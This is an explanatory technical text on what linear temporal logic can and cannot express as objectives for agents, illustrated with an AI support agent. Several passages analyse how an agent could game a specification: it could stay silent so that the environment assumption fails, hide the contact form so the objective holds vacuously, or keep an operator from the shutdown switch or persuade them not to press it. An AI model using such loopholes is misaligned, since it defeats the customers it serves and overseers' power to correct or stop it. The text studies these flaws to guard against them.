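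This indifference causes a problem for an agent that maximises the satisfaction probability. Suppose the agent can answer or wait, and nothing is lost by waiting. The best achievable probability of `F answer` is 1 now and will still be 1 after another step of waiting, so waiting always looks as good as answering. An agent that compares only these probabilities and breaks ties in favour of waiting never answers. A learning method has to prevent this some other way. The problem shrinks if delay carries a risk. If the customer gives up with probability 0.01 at each step, answering at once has value 1 and answering after ten steps has value 0.904, so the agent hurries. It still has no reason to hurry for a customer who will wait indefinitely.

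`G F answer` also sets no minimum frequency for answers. An agent that answers only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies it, although it gives only 20 answers in the first million steps and 30 in the first billion, and the share of steps with an answer tends to 0. If customers send requests at all the other steps, `G(request → F answer)` is also true, because every wait is finite, even though the waits have no upper bound.

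A fixed deadline solves part of this, and LTL can express one. To require an answer within three steps of each request, one nests the next operator:

`G(request → X(answer ∨ X(answer ∨ X answer)))`.

The formula is now a safety property. A request followed by three steps without an answer is a bad prefix, and a monitor can detect it at a definite step. The formula gets longer as the deadline does, so a deadline of three thousand steps would be tedious to write. The deadline also counts steps, which correspond to seconds only if the designer defines them that way. The larger limitation is that the formula treats an answer at the third step the same as one at the first, and an answer at the fourth the same as no answer.

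A support desk usually has a softer goal, in which sooner is better than later and late is better than never. No LTL formula can express this preference, because a formula only divides traces into two groups and the preference has many grades. Three formulas could set deadlines of 3, 30 and 300 steps, but something outside LTL would have to determine how much meeting each deadline is worth. Graded logics that discount delay include this weighting.

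### Weak and strong fairness

Fairness properties are recurrence and reactivity properties with a particular job. They arose from programs in which several processes compete for attention, where the worry is that a scheduler might pass over one of them forever. Let `ask_B` be true when a customer, B, has a request open, and `serve_B` when the agent deals with it. There are three standard conditions:

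- Unconditional fairness, `G F serve_B`: the agent serves B infinitely often.
- Weak fairness, `F G ask_B → G F serve_B`: if from some point on B asks at every step, the agent serves B infinitely often.
- Strong fairness, `G F ask_B → G F serve_B`: if B asks infinitely often, the agent serves B infinitely often.

Weak and strong fairness differ when a customer asks only intermittently. Suppose B opens a chat at every even step and closes it at every odd step, and the agent never serves B. Weak fairness still holds, because it requires service only if B asks continuously from some point on. Strong fairness fails because B asks infinitely often and is never served. The table compares four runs in which the agent never serves B, and includes the ordinary response formula.

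| B's behaviour | Unconditional | Weak | Strong | `G(ask_B → F serve_B)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks at every step | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| asks at every other step | violated | satisfied | violated | violated |
| asks once | violated | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| never asks | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

Even strong fairness does not guarantee a reply to a customer who writes only once. The response formula does, so it is usually the better choice for a support desk. Weak and strong fairness suit repeated opportunities, such as a process that keeps trying to acquire a lock. Manna and Pnueli associate strong fairness with communication and synchronisation, where an opportunity can come and go.

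An agent can meet all three of these conditions without treating people equally. Suppose customers A and B both ask for service at every step, and the agent serves one of them per step, repeating a pattern of A 999 times and then B once forever. The agent serves both infinitely often, so all three conditions hold for both. They would still hold if the agent served B only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, even though B's share of the service would fall towards zero.

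LTL can do somewhat better by regulating the order of service. `G(serve_A → X(¬serve_A W serve_B))` forbids the agent to serve A twice without serving B in between, so A's total is never more than one ahead of B's. This rule is rigid, since A must wait even when B wants nothing. Another option is first-come-first-served, which Alpern and Schneider list as a safety property. It restricts the order of service but doesn't guarantee any service, so an agent that serves no one satisfies it. LTL cannot express a rule that each customer should receive a roughly equal share over the long run, because that requires counting.

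### Fairness as an assumption

So far fairness has been a requirement on the agent, but the same formulas often describe what the agent may assume about its environment. In the earlier database example, each query fails with probability 0.1, and a retrying agent doesn't satisfy `F answer` as a constraint because of the one run in which every query fails. The assumption `G F query → G F data`, where `data` means a successful query, excludes that run. It requires that if the agent keeps querying, some queries keep succeeding. In every run that satisfies this assumption, the retrying agent eventually answers.

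Researchers in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a program or strategy that makes a formula true whatever its environment does, rely heavily on such assumptions. The usual form of a specification is an implication,

$$\text{assumption} \to \text{guarantee}.$$

General LTL synthesis can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, by Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, therefore studies a restricted form, GR(1). The core of GR(1) is an implication with fairness conditions on both sides: if each of certain conditions holds infinitely often, then each of certain goals must too. The effort of synthesis then grows only with the square of the number of states.

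Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, show how to compute the assumption itself. They start with a goal that no strategy can guarantee and compute what the environment would have to do to make it achievable. Their algorithm first removes as few of the environment's moves as possible, then requires the environment to take some of the remaining moves fairly. Finding the smallest set of fair moves is computationally hard, so they settle for a set from which no move can be dropped.

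### When the assumption is false

A false assumption makes the whole specification true. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, object that this lets the system behave arbitrarily after an assumption is violated, and that violations are inevitable because no designer fully knows the environment in advance. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give the example of a flight control system built to handle fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. When the 101st plane arrives, the specification is satisfied whatever the system does, so it may stop serving planes altogether. The formula does not favour milder responses, such as ignoring one plane or slowing down a little.

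Worse, the agent may be able to make the assumption false itself. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises the owners a win provided that none of the team's players is injured. The coach can honour the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Their formal example carries over to the support desk almost unchanged:

`(G F request ∧ G(request → X(¬request W answer))) → G(request → F answer)`.

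The assumption says that customers keep making requests forever (`G F request`) and that, after each request, they wait for an answer before making another. An agent can satisfy the formula by never answering. After the first request, customers must either stop asking, which makes the first part of the assumption false, or ask again without an answer, which makes the second part false. Either way the assumption fails, so the formula is true.

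Synthesis tools do find such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of six cells with two robots in it. The robot under design must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The specification assumes that the other robot visits the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often, and so never blocks the narrow middle passage permanently. A sensible strategy is to wait for the other robot to pass and then go through. The synthesis tool slugs instead returned a strategy in which the robot waits until the other one has gone up, moves into the lower left corner, and stays there forever. The other robot can then never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the specification is satisfied even though neither robot keeps visiting its two corners.

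In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) tested whether a controller could escape its guarantees by preventing its assumptions from holding in 79 specifications, and concluded that this was a frequent problem. Their software also finds a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem, which helps in rewriting the specification.

An agent can also exploit finite traces, where `G F data` means only that the last step has data. If the agent decides when the chat ends, it can end it right after a failed query. This makes the database assumption false, so the implication from assumption to goal is true even if the agent hasn't met the goal. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) prevents this by interpreting the assumption over infinite traces and the goal over finite ones.

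### Repairs

Some repairs change the meaning of the implication. Under the semantics that GR(1) synthesis uses, the system must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. These semantics would rule out the silent strategy if the support agent had to answer at the next step, because the agent would miss that deadline before any customer had broken a rule. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues show that they don't help when the guarantee is `F answer`. That guarantee sets no deadline, so the agent has not yet violated it when the assumption becomes impossible to keep.

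Other papers restrict which assumptions a designer may write. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) treats an assumption as a non-empty set of environment strategies. If the set were empty, every agent strategy would achieve every goal. *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) also requires that, for every trace the assumption allows, some environment strategy can produce that trace and enforces the assumption against any agent.

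For example, suppose a designer assumes that if the agent ever issues a refund, the database is up at every step. A trace with no refunds satisfies that formula even if the database is down. But the agent could always issue a refund later, so a database that enforced the assumption would have to be up from the start, and that trace would never occur. The agent can therefore ignore such traces when planning. Aminof and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the remaining traces, and prove that another LTL formula always describes them. Fairness constraints on the effects of actions pass their test, but the assumption about patient customers fails because no customer can guarantee it if the agent stays silent.

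Such a test also rejects some reasonable assumptions. The assumption in the maze fails because no robot can guarantee that it will reach a corner if another robot never leaves it, even though a good strategy exists for the maze. Any assumption about people whom the agent can obstruct fails for the same reason.

Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and instead require a strategy that always leaves the environment some way to meet its liveness assumptions, at every point of every run. Their algorithm finds the sensible strategy in the maze, and its running time grows with the number of states at the same rate as that of ordinary GR(1) synthesis. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) likewise shows how to construct controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when doing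 so would benefit the controller.

No LTL formula can express this requirement because, as Majumdar and colleagues point out, it isn't a property of traces. If a customer gets one answer and never writes again, the trace is the same whether the agent would have accepted a second question or had already blocked the customer's account. The two cases differ in what could have happened at each point, but an LTL formula is evaluated only on what did happen.

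A further approach is to rank the outcomes. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues set out the preferences behind several methods as small tables of payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers within a column matters:

| Outcome | Plain implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| assumption and guarantee both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| only the guarantee holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| only the assumption holds | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
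| neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The plain implication is fully satisfied even when the coach injures a player and loses. Under the error-resilient ranking, the system still does better by meeting its guarantees after the assumption has failed. The cooperative ranking puts last the outcome in which both the assumption and the guarantees fail. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) builds strategies from a hierarchy of this kind, which places the system's guarantees above the environment's assumptions. Whenever possible, the strategies must also leave open some environment behaviour under which the guarantees hold. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair the controller of a robot already in operation after one of the controller's assumptions about the environment has been violated.

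An agent that maximises a probability can often do without the assumption. If the database fails at random, the chance that it fails forever is 0, so the objective doesn't need to exclude that run. Suppose that, if the agent tries, it answers every request with probability 0.9. Under the implication about patient, loyal customers, trying and staying silent both score 1, because any request that never gets an answer makes the assumption false. Under the guarantee alone, trying scores 0.9, and staying silent scores 0 once a customer has asked.

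Even then, `G(request → F answer)` is true if nobody ever makes a request, so an agent that can hide the contact form before the first customer arrives can satisfy it with probability 1 and has no reason to do the harder work of answering requests. Adding `G F request` to the objective would prevent this, but it would also reward the agent for making sure customers keep having problems.

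## Yes-or-no requirements that no LTL formula states

Suppose the company requires the support agent to run an identity check at every even-numbered step, counting from 0, and allows any action at the odd ones. Every trace either meets this rule or breaks it, and a monitor needs only one bit of memory to track whether the current step is even. Yet Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that no LTL formula is true of exactly the traces that meet the rule.

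### Counting steps

Wolper considers an obvious attempt, which for the support agent would be

`verify ∧ G(verify → X ¬verify) ∧ G(¬verify → X verify)`.

This formula forces checks and gaps to alternate strictly, so it rejects a trace with a check at every step, even though the rule permits that trace. `verify ∧ G(verify → X X verify)` is also too strict, because a single voluntary check at an odd step would force the agent to check at every later odd step.

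Wolper proves that no LTL formula states this rule by considering traces with a check at every step except step i. Such a trace breaks the rule if i is even and meets it if i is odd. But a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all these traces once i is greater than n. For example, a formula with three "next" operators has the same truth value whether the missing check is at step 4, which breaks the rule, or at step 5, which doesn't.

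The proof works up from the smallest parts of the formula. An X drops the first step, which brings the gap one step closer and uses up one of the n operators. G, F and U evaluate their parts from each step onwards. From step 1 onwards, the trace with the gap at 5 is identical to the trace with the gap at 4, so its only extra starting point is step 0. The parts of the formula have the same values at step 0 as at step 1, so the extra starting point doesn't change the value of the G, F or U formula. The same proof shows that no LTL formula states "every third step" or "every tenth step".

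On finite sequences, LTL can define exactly the star-free sets, a result that *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) credits to Kamp and to McNaughton and Papert. A regular expression describes a set of sequences by joining pieces, offering alternatives and repeating a piece any number of times (the Kleene star). A set is star-free if an expression can describe it without the star, using "everything except" where needed. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the corresponding result for infinite traces, and characterises the definable sets as those that cannot count in cycles. Once a block of steps has occurred often enough in a row, one more repetition does not change whether the trace belongs to the set. The even-step rule fails this condition because each extra check before the gap reverses the verdict.

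That paper also shows that LTL can express any objective that a finite automaton can recognise and that requires no memory. An objective requires no memory if a player who can win a game with that objective can always win by looking only at the current position. The converse fails, because LTL can express the goal of issuing exactly one refund, which requires memory.

Wolper offers several ways to require p at every even step. The regular expression `(p; True)^ω` describes p, then anything, repeated forever. A formula could also assert that some hidden proposition q is true at exactly the even steps, and that p is true whenever q is. If formulas can use such hidden propositions without restriction, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Wolper's own extension adds operators defined by simple grammars, which are equivalent to finite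 automata. With this extension, deciding satisfiability stays in the same complexity class as for LTL, and the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

A designer can also make q visible by adding a clock that supplies a proposition `even` to the agent's world. The rule becomes `G(even → verify)`, and the clock needs one bit of state. LTL can even specify the clock, since `even` strictly alternates between true and false, so little besides storing the bit is left outside the formula. The same method works for any requirement that a finite automaton can recognise, if the designer encodes the automaton's state in extra propositions.

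This gap in LTL probably matters little for a support desk. A company that asks for a check every second step would usually accept at least one check in any two consecutive steps, which LTL can express as `G(verify ∨ X verify)`.

### Long-run frequency

Service targets cause more trouble. Let `error` be true at each step where the agent makes a mistake, and suppose the company requires at least 90 per cent of steps to be free of errors in the long run:

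$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\,i<n : \text{no error at step } i\,\}\big|\ \ge\ 0.9.$$

The requirement uses the lower limit (lim inf) because the running share of clean steps may keep rising and falling without settling. `G F ¬error` is much weaker, since it allows the share of clean steps to shrink towards zero.

No finite automaton can recognise the traces that meet the target. Consider a run with 9 clean steps and 1 error, then 18 clean steps and 2 errors, then 27 and 3, and so on. The running share of clean steps never falls below 0.9, so an automaton for the target would have to accept this trace. If the automaton has N states, then during any stretch of more than N errors it must return to a state it has already visited in that stretch, and the errors in between form a loop.

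We can repeat the loop in each such stretch until the errors there outnumber all the steps before the stretch. The automaton still visits the same states infinitely often, so it also accepts the new trace, even though the running share now falls below one half again and again. Since every LTL formula has a finite automaton, LTL can't express the target, and Wolper's grammar operators can't either.

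*Characterizing Omega-Regularity through Finite-Memory Determinacy of Games on Infinite Graphs* (2021) likewise uses growing blocks of +1 and −1 to show that no finite memory suffices for the requirement that the long-run average be at least 0. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) proves that finite automata can't even recognise the sequences whose long-run average exists, and that adding a stack doesn't change this.

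LTL can express a frequency requirement when the number of steps is fixed, though the formula is long. If a chat lasts exactly 100 steps and at least 90 must be free of errors, the eleventh error breaks the rule, so a counter only has to reach eleven to detect a violation. *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Series of Events* (2026) builds a logic for series of fixed length and tests whether the events so far are compatible with a required frequency. For instance, if the first three of four coin tosses are tails, an even split is already impossible.

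For infinite runs, *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt and Krčál, 2015) adds an operator $\mathsf{G}^p$ to LTL, which requires a formula to hold at a share of at least p of the steps. The target becomes $\mathsf{G}^{0.9}\,\neg \textit{error}$. The paper first treats Markov chains, which are MDPs with one action in each state. A run of a finite chain eventually settles in a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The algorithm computes what share of its time the run spends in each of these states and how likely the formula is to hold from there. If the resulting average is at least p, it marks the group with a new proposition, α, and replaces the frequency requirement with `F α`.

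An extra proposition therefore lets LTL express the target, but α depends on the model's probabilities, not on the errors in a particular run. If the model underestimates the error rate, the formula can be true of runs that miss the target.

When the agent has to choose its actions, even simple targets can require unlimited memory. Forejt and Krčál describe a network service that must go down for maintenance infinitely often while answering queries with frequency 1. It can do both by making maintenance rarer and rarer. A policy with finite memory in a finite model can't do this, because it either keeps doing maintenance at some positive rate or eventually stops. For a fragment of the logic in which every required frequency is 1, Forejt and Krčál can compute the highest achievable probability as fast as for ordinary LTL.

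Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2020), in *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"*, study a different operator, a relaxed "until" under which φ must hold at a minimum share of the steps before ψ holds. They prove that no algorithm can decide whether a formula with this operator is satisfiable. If two kinds of event can't coincide and each must fill at least half of a stretch of steps, they must occur equally often. Formulas can therefore compare counts of any size, which is enough to simulate a general computer.

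A designer could instead track the running share outside the formula and supply a proposition `above` that is true whenever the share is at least 0.89. `F G above` requires the share to stay at 0.89 or higher from some point on. Every run that meets the 90 per cent target passes, but so do some that fall slightly short, and an exact version would need a separate formula for every threshold below 0.9. The counts used to compute the share also grow without limit, so the model has infinitely many states and methods for finite MDPs don't directly apply. A designer could avoid the formula by using a reward averaged over the long run.

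### What remains possible

Let `off` be true from the moment an operator shuts the agent down for good. A company may want shutdown to remain possible at all times without wanting it to happen. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues made a similar demand of corrigible agents, which are agents that accept correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the demand as requiring that programmers keep their power to correct the system or turn it off while it develops.

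`F off` is too strong, because it requires a shutdown. So is "not never", `¬G ¬off`, which is equivalent to `F off` in LTL. Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, explains that the two differ in meaning only if time branches. "Not never" can then mean that the event happens in some possible future, while "sometime" can mean that it happens in all of them. LTL can't make this distinction because each formula is evaluated on a single trace, which contains only one future.

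No LTL formula can state that shutdown is always possible. A system meets an LTL requirement if all its traces satisfy the formula, so removing some of its traces leaves a system that still meets the requirement. Suppose an agent has a working off switch that the operator may press at any step or never. Its traces include one in which it runs forever and others in which it shuts down after one step, two steps and so on. If we remove every trace except the one that runs forever, shutdown becomes impossible. But the remaining system still meets every LTL formula that the original met, including any formula meant to require that shutdown be possible.

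An agent that settles on a narrower strategy removes traces in this way. Doing so can never violate an LTL constraint that the agent already satisfied, even if the lost traces were the only ones in which somebody could stop it. The same problem arose for assumptions about the environment with the blocked customer account.

Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic (CTL) can express the requirement as `AG EF off`, which means "from every point on every path, some path leads to off". But Lamport proved that linear-time and branching-time logic can each express things the other can't. For example, CTL has no equivalent of `F G ¬leak`.

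Lamport returned to the subject in *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998), where he argued that possibility properties are useful for checking the model. If the model rules out events that the real system can't prevent, the model is wrong. One such property is that a user can press "q" and then see a "q" on the screen. Users may not need this property for its own sake, since it seems enough to require that no "q" appears unless someone types it and that a typed "q" eventually appears, but proving it checks the model. For any one system, Lamport also shows how to write a formula that is valid exactly if a given event is always possible. The formula has to include the system's own specification, so it doesn't carry over to another system.

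The same approach would replace the shutdown requirement with `G(press → F off)`, where `press` means that the operator presses the switch. This requirement is reasonable for a keyboard, but an agent can satisfy it without ever shutting down by keeping the operator from the switch. Adding a proposition `switch_works` and requiring `G switch_works`, an ordinary safety property, fixes this. Lamport makes the same point about actions that must always be available. The hard part is then the labelling function, which must detect a cut wire, a revoked password or an operator whom the agent has persuaded not to press.

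Probabilities can also express the requirement. In a finite model with a finite-memory policy, shutdown always remains possible if and only if `F off` has probability 1, because an event that always remains possible in such a system eventually happens with probability 1. An agent maximising that probability would have a reason to keep the switch working, but it would score just as well by pressing the switch itself. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also discusses, the agent must neither prevent nor cause the press.

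### Comparing one run with another

A customer, A, asks the agent a yes-or-no question, and the answer must not depend on a secret about another customer, B. Both answers are harmless in themselves. Suppose the secret is a single bit and consider three agents:

| Agent | Answer if the secret is 0 | Answer if the secret is 1 | Independent of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| always answers no | no | no | yes |
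| always answers yes | yes | yes | yes |
| reveals the secret | no | yes | no |

An LTL formula that accepts the first two agents must be true of all four combinations of secret and answer. Both of the third agent's traces are among these four, so the formula accepts that agent too.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced the name "hyperproperty" for a requirement on the whole set of a system's traces. One of their main examples is independence from secrets, which security researchers call noninterference. Their examples also include service targets. Requiring a mean response time under one second in each run is a property of single traces, but requiring it over all runs together is a requirement on the whole set. If nine chats average 0.5 seconds each and a tenth chat of the same length averages 3 seconds, the overall mean is 0.75 seconds, so the service meets the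 target for all runs together but misses the target for each run.

HyperLTL, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced, adds "for all traces" and "there is a trace" to LTL. With `in` and `out` standing for everything that A sends and receives, the privacy requirement is, in a form that *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) gives,

$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'.\ \ \mathsf{G}(in_{\pi}\leftrightarrow in_{\pi'})\rightarrow \mathsf{G}(out_{\pi}\leftrightarrow out_{\pi'}).$$

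If A sends the same messages in any two runs, A must receive the same replies in both, regardless of B's data. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) notes that HyperLTL cannot express many hyperproperties either.

Plain LTL can express this requirement if the model contains two copies of the agent running side by side. Each trace then records both runs, and the formula `G same_in → G same_out` compares them. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this method works whenever a fixed number of finite runs is enough to demonstrate a violation. The method is useful for testing an agent before release, but a monitor watching one live chat has only one of the two runs. To get the other, it would have to replay the chat with B's data changed.

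Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ even if the secret had no influence. Generalised noninterference allows for this by requiring, for any two runs, a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second. Two copies are no longer enough, because the requirement asserts that another run exists. The requirement is also weak, because an agent that reveals the secret bit in 99 per cent of runs and gives the opposite bit in the rest still satisfies it, since every answer remains possible with every secret.

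A company may do better with a stricter rule that LTL can express. If `reads_other` is true whenever the agent opens a record belonging to anyone but the current customer, then `G ¬reads_other` is a safety property that a filter on tool calls can enforce. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) describes earlier work by van der Meyden and Zhang that likewise reduced noninterference to safety properties in standard logics. `G ¬reads_other` forbids some harmless look-ups, and it protects B only if the agent has no other source of B's data, such as notes from an earlier chat.

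## Degrees of success

Suppose a customer sends one request, and the support agent can answer at the next step, answer after fifty steps, or never answer. Most companies would rank these three policies in that order, but no LTL formula produces this ranking if nothing in the environment happens by chance. Each policy then yields a single trace, and a formula is either true or false of that trace, so the satisfaction probability is 1 or 0. The formula would have to be false of the slow policy's trace to rank the prompt policy above it, and true of the same trace to rank the slow policy above the silent one.

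*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves this with an even simpler environment. It has one state and three actions, A, B and C, which all lead back to that state. No formula ranks "always A" first, "always B" second and "always C" third. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions produce this ranking, whether the designer discounts later rewards or averages all rewards over the long run.

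The result is Proposition 3.6 in Subramani and colleagues' comparison of 17 ways to specify an objective. They treat an objective as a ranking of all the policies in an environment, with ties allowed. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. LTL ranks policies by their probability of satisfying a formula. Every transition in the environment counts as an atomic proposition, so the failure isn't due to a lack of propositions.

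The comparison covers only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone, because common learning algorithms produce these. The agent that waits fifty steps is stationary only if the state includes a clock. Allowing policies with memory doesn't help LTL, because the larger set still contains the three stationary policies that no formula can rank.

LTL can still identify the best of the three policies, since only the prompt one satisfies `G(request → X answer)`. An agent that finds this policy doesn't need the rest of the ranking. But training often stops short of the optimum, which is why Subramani and colleagues compare rankings and not just best policies. If an agent has learned to answer after fifty steps, this formula gives it no credit for cutting the wait to five.

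When chance plays a part, satisfaction probabilities can take many values, so a formula can rank any number of policies. But they measure how likely success is, not how good it is. Suppose a slow agent always answers after fifty steps, while a quick agent answers after one step in 99% of runs and never answers in the rest. The slow agent ranks higher because it satisfies `F answer` with probability 1, while the quick agent does so with probability 0.99.

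### Quality functions

Graded logics replace true and false with a satisfaction value, a number that says how well a trace meets a formula. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, define one called LTL[F], where the F stands for a set of functions that the designer adds, not for "eventually". Its values lie between 0 and 1. An atomic proposition has value 1 if it is true at the current step and 0 if it isn't, and the usual operators become arithmetic:

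- `¬φ` has value 1 minus the value of φ.
- `φ ∧ ψ` has the smaller of the two values, and `φ ∨ ψ` the larger.
- `X φ` has the value of φ at the next step.
- `G φ` has the smallest value that φ takes from the current step on, and `F φ` the largest.

With these operators alone, every value is still 0 or 1. Intermediate values come from the added functions. Two useful ones multiply a value by a constant λ and take a weighted average:

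$$[\![\nabla_{\lambda}\varphi]\!]=\lambda\,[\![\varphi]\!],\qquad [\![\varphi\oplus_{\lambda}\psi]\!]=\lambda\,[\![\varphi]\!]+(1-\lambda)\,[\![\psi]\!].$$

A formula in *Automatic Generation of Quality Specifications*, by Almagor, Avni and Kupferman, needs only new proposition names to suit the support desk:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\textit{request}\rightarrow(\mathsf{X}\,\textit{answer}\ \vee\ \nabla_{1/2}\,\mathsf{F}\,\textit{answer})\big).$$

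Its value is 1 if every request gets an answer at the next step, 1/2 if every request gets an answer but some answers come later, and 0 if some request never gets one. The three policies therefore score 1, 1/2 and 0, the ranking that no LTL formula could give.

Quality functions can also lower the score of a formula that is true only because nothing happened. The previous objective, `G(request → F answer)`, gave the full score to an agent that hid the contact form before the first customer arrived. Almagor and colleagues handle a similar case by adding a condition, which here would be `¬∇_{3/4} G ¬request`. If no request ever arrives, this condition has value 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. Since "and" takes the smaller value, the whole formula then scores at most 1/4.

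A drawback of using minimums is that the score depends only on the worst response on the trace. Because G takes the smallest value, one late answer among a million lowers the score of the formula above to 1/2, and further late answers don't lower it again.

In a random environment, an agent can maximise the expected satisfaction value, which depends on both how likely success is and how good it is. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2016) shows how this differs from maximising the worst value. In its example, a controller must replace a battery at one of the stations that appear at random over k steps. Replacing it at step t has value t/k, because early replacement wastes battery life, and passing every station without replacing it has value 0.

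If k = 100 and each step has a one-in-ten chance of a station, a controller that uses the first station is guaranteed a value of at least 1/100, but its expected value is only about 0.1. A controller that waits until step 50 and then uses the next station has an expected value of about 0.58, but about one run in 200 scores 0. Almagor and Kupferman also solve a mixed version, which maximises the expected value while keeping the value above a chosen minimum with probability 1.

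### Delay

The formula with ∇ has one grade for all late answers. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, add operators under which the value falls with every step of waiting. A discounting function η assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each delay, decreases strictly, and tends to 0. The discounted "eventually" then has the value

$$[\![\mathsf{F}_{\eta}\,\varphi]\!]=\sup_{i\ge 0}\ \eta(i)\cdot[\![\varphi \text{ at step } i]\!],$$

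where sup, the least upper bound, is the largest of the numbers if there is one. With η(i) = 0.9ⁱ, an answer that arrives i steps after the request gives `F_η answer` the value 0.9ⁱ. The choice of factor matters a great deal:

| Answer arrives after | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| 5 steps | 0.590 | 0.951 |
| 50 steps | 0.005 | 0.605 |
| never | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the slow agent from the earlier comparison has an expected value of 0.005 and the quick agent has 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, so the quick agent now ranks first. But answering after fifty steps is worth hardly more than never answering, so an agent that is already very late has little reason to finish.

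Prohibitions can use discounting too. `G_η ¬leak` has value 1 − 0.9ⁱ if the first leak occurs at step i, which gives 0.65 for a leak at step 10 and 0.995 for one at step 50. This rewards the agent for postponing the first leak. Later leaks don't affect the value, because it is a minimum over the discounted steps rather than a sum.

### Margins

Signal temporal logic (STL), which engineers use for signals such as speed or temperature, measures the margin by which a signal meets a numerical bound. For example, `G(wait ≤ 30)` requires every customer's wait to stay within 30 seconds. The margin of `wait ≤ 30`, called robustness in the STL literature, is 30 − wait. As in LTL[F], "and" and G take the smallest margin, and "or" and F take the largest. "Not" reverses the margin's sign.

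With a bound of 30 seconds, the formula has a margin of 18 if the longest wait is 12 seconds, 1 if it is 29 seconds, and −15 if it is 45 seconds. A positive margin means that the formula is true. A negative one means that it is false, and its size shows how badly the trace misses the bound. Subramani and colleagues leave STL out of their comparison because it is equivalent to LTL when time is discrete. That equivalence holds for STL's true-or-false verdicts, but its margins can rank three policies in a deterministic environment, where the verdicts can only sort them into two groups.

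Margins in different units don't combine well. Suppose a formula also caps refunds at 500 dollars, and on one trace the largest refund is 480 dollars and the longest wait is 12 seconds. The refund's margin is 20 and the wait's is 18, so the wait's is smaller. If refunds are measured in thousands of dollars instead, the refund's margin becomes 0.02 and is now the smaller one. The formula is true either way, but the units determine which of the two goals the agent has a reason to improve.

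### The computational price

Checking and synthesis are only a little harder for LTL[F] than for LTL, although an LTL[F] formula can have exponentially many values. For instance, repeatedly averaging 21 propositions can give about a million different values. Almagor and colleagues show that, if the added functions are easy to compute, checking a system against an LTL[F] formula still takes memory polynomial in the formula's length, and synthesis still takes doubly exponential time. Almagor and Kupferman prove that maximising the expected value against a random environment is in the same complexity class as ordinary LTL synthesis.

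Discounted formulas can have infinitely many values, but an algorithm can still decide whether every trace of a system reaches a given threshold. For discounting by a constant factor, this takes at most polynomial memory in the size of the formula and the threshold. The algorithm can ignore everything beyond a certain step, which Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014) call an event horizon in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*. For example, with a factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.01, an answer more than 43 steps away can't bring `F_η answer` up to the threshold.

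Finding the best trace is harder, partly because there may not be one. Suppose a company wants to pay a refund eventually but as late as possible, and writes this as `F refund ∧ G_η ¬refund`. With a factor of 0.9, first paying at step i has value 1 − 0.9ⁱ, and never paying has value 0. Each step of delay raises the value towards 1, but no trace reaches 1.

Adding the average operator to discounted LTL makes some problems impossible for any algorithm to solve in general. These include deciding whether every trace exceeds a given value, and checking a system against a threshold. Averaging φ with `¬ψ` gives

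$$\tfrac12[\![\varphi]\!]+\tfrac12\big(1-[\![\psi]\!]\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big([\![\varphi]\!]-[\![\psi]\!]\big),$$

which is at least 1/2 exactly when φ has at least the value of ψ. Formulas can therefore compare two discounted values exactly, and a discounted value can encode a delay of any length. *Discounting in LTL* proves the result by using such formulas to simulate a machine with two counters, for which no algorithm can decide whether it halts. A single discounting function is enough for the proof. Multiplying values by constants causes no such trouble.

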